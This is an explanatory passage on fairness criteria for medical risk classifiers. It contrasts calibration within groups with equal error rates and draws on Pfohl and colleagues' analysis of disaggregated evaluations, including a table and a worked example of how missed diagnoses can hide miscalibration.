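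Researchers disagree partly because the criteria measure different things. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) suggests that equal precision tends to matter more to the person making the decision, and equal error rates to the people it affects. Similarly, a doctor who treats patients above a certain risk needs that risk to mean the same thing in every group, while an ill patient cares more about the chance of being missed. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prefer to strengthen calibration. An earlier version of Chouldechova's paper, *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016), argues that equal error rates are sometimes worth some loss of calibration.

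*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) argues that equal performance across groups is an unreliable measure of fairness in health care, because even the best possible model usually performs differently when patients differ between groups. The paper works out which criteria such a model satisfies under different assumptions.

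| How the groups differ | Does a score mean the same risk in each group? | Are error rates equal? |
|---|---|---|
| Patient characteristics, but not their link to the outcome | Yes | Not in general |
| Prevalence only | If the model uses group membership | If the model doesn't use it |
| How the disease appears | If the model uses group membership | Not in general |

The second row probably applies to few chest X-ray classifiers, because networks can recognise sex and race from these images, and the row requires images of ill patients to look the same in every group, and likewise images of healthy patients. Pfohl and colleagues recommend stating such assumptions. They also recommend reporting the usual results for each group together with a comparison that adjusts for relevant differences between the groups' patients.

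Calibration within groups is a sensible first requirement when doctors act on a predicted probability, but it isn't sufficient. A classifier could be perfectly calibrated within a group by giving everyone in it the group's average risk. If that average is 10% and doctors treat only patients above 20%, they will miss every ill patient in the group. A hospital also needs to know what share of ill patients the classifier detects in each group. That share matters even more for a screening tool that only outputs "refer" or "don't refer".

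Both checks depend on representative data and accurate diagnoses. Pfohl and colleagues show that a model can be calibrated in the available data but not among the patients it will serve, for example when both illness and group membership affect who is included in the data. Missed diagnoses can hide miscalibration as well as a gap in error rates. If doctors overlook 30% of cases in one group, a true risk of 20% appears as 14% in the records, so a classifier that predicts 14% passes the calibration check.
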